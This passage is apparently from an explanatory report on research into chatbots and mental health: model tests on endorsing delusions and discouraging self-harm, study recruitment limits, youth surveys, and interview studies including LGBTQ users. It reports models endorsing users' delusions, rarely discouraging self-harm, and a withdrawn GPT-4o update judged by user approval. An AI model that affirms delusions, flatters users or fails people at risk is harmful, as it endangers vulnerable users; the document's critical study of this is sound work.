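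A good result on delusions does not predict a good result on self-harm. Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed delusions, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions seven times as often as Qwen but discouraged self-harm much more often. Developers therefore need to measure the two separately.

The measure of discouragement is also crude. A reply that asks someone what happened that day may be what a clinician would want and still not count as discouraging self-harm. Some of GPT-5.4's 30% may be replies of this kind. The finding about long conversations is easier to apply to self-harm because OpenAI has acknowledged the same weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards.

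The participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) weren't typical users. Researchers found them through social media, public announcements, personal referrals and a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them. People who never recognised their beliefs as delusions would be unlikely to volunteer. A broader study, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), examined 185 reports from users and people who knew them, 102 of which were judged to involve delusions. A test built around delusions probably misses many of the other harms that people report.

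### What users say

Surveys include people whose conversations never led to a lawsuit or a hospital visit. In early 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13% had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and the share was 22% among those aged 18 to 21. Of everyone who had sought such advice, about 93% found it helpful.

That last figure is based on only about 140 people, and it measures approval rather than safety, as did the user trial of OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update.

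In 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI companions. About a third of those who used companions had discussed something important with one instead of a person. A similar share had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, though that could mean anything from an odd remark to encouragement of self-harm.

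In a study published in 2024, Steven Siddals and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for their mental health. Many valued having somewhere to talk without judgement, and some said the chatbot had helped them with relationships or grief. But some felt rejected when a safety response interrupted a conversation about something painful. This supports Judd and colleagues' concern about withdrawal, although the interviews can't show how common the experience is.

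There is less evidence on LGBTQ users. In 2024 Zilin Ma and colleagues published interviews with 18 LGBTQ people and 13 others who had used chatbots for mental health support. The LGBTQ participants often turned to chatbots because they lacked support elsewhere, and some used them to rehearse coming out. They liked the immediate, sympathetic replies, but found that chatbots often gave generic advice and misunderstood their situation. For example, advice to leave a homophobic workplace is of little use to someone who can't afford to lose the job.

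These complaints don't necessarily contradict the experiments in which models overemphasized a user's identity. A model can mention that someone is gay in every reply and still fail to account for what they might lose by coming out.

General surveys are too small to fill this gap. About 140 young people in McBain and colleagues' survey had sought advice. If a fifth of them were LGBTQ, that would be about 28 people, too few to compare gay, bisexual and transgender users. Surveys of minors also usually need a parent's permission. Teenagers who haven't come out at home may not take part or answer truthfully, yet they may be among the most likely to confide in a chatbot.
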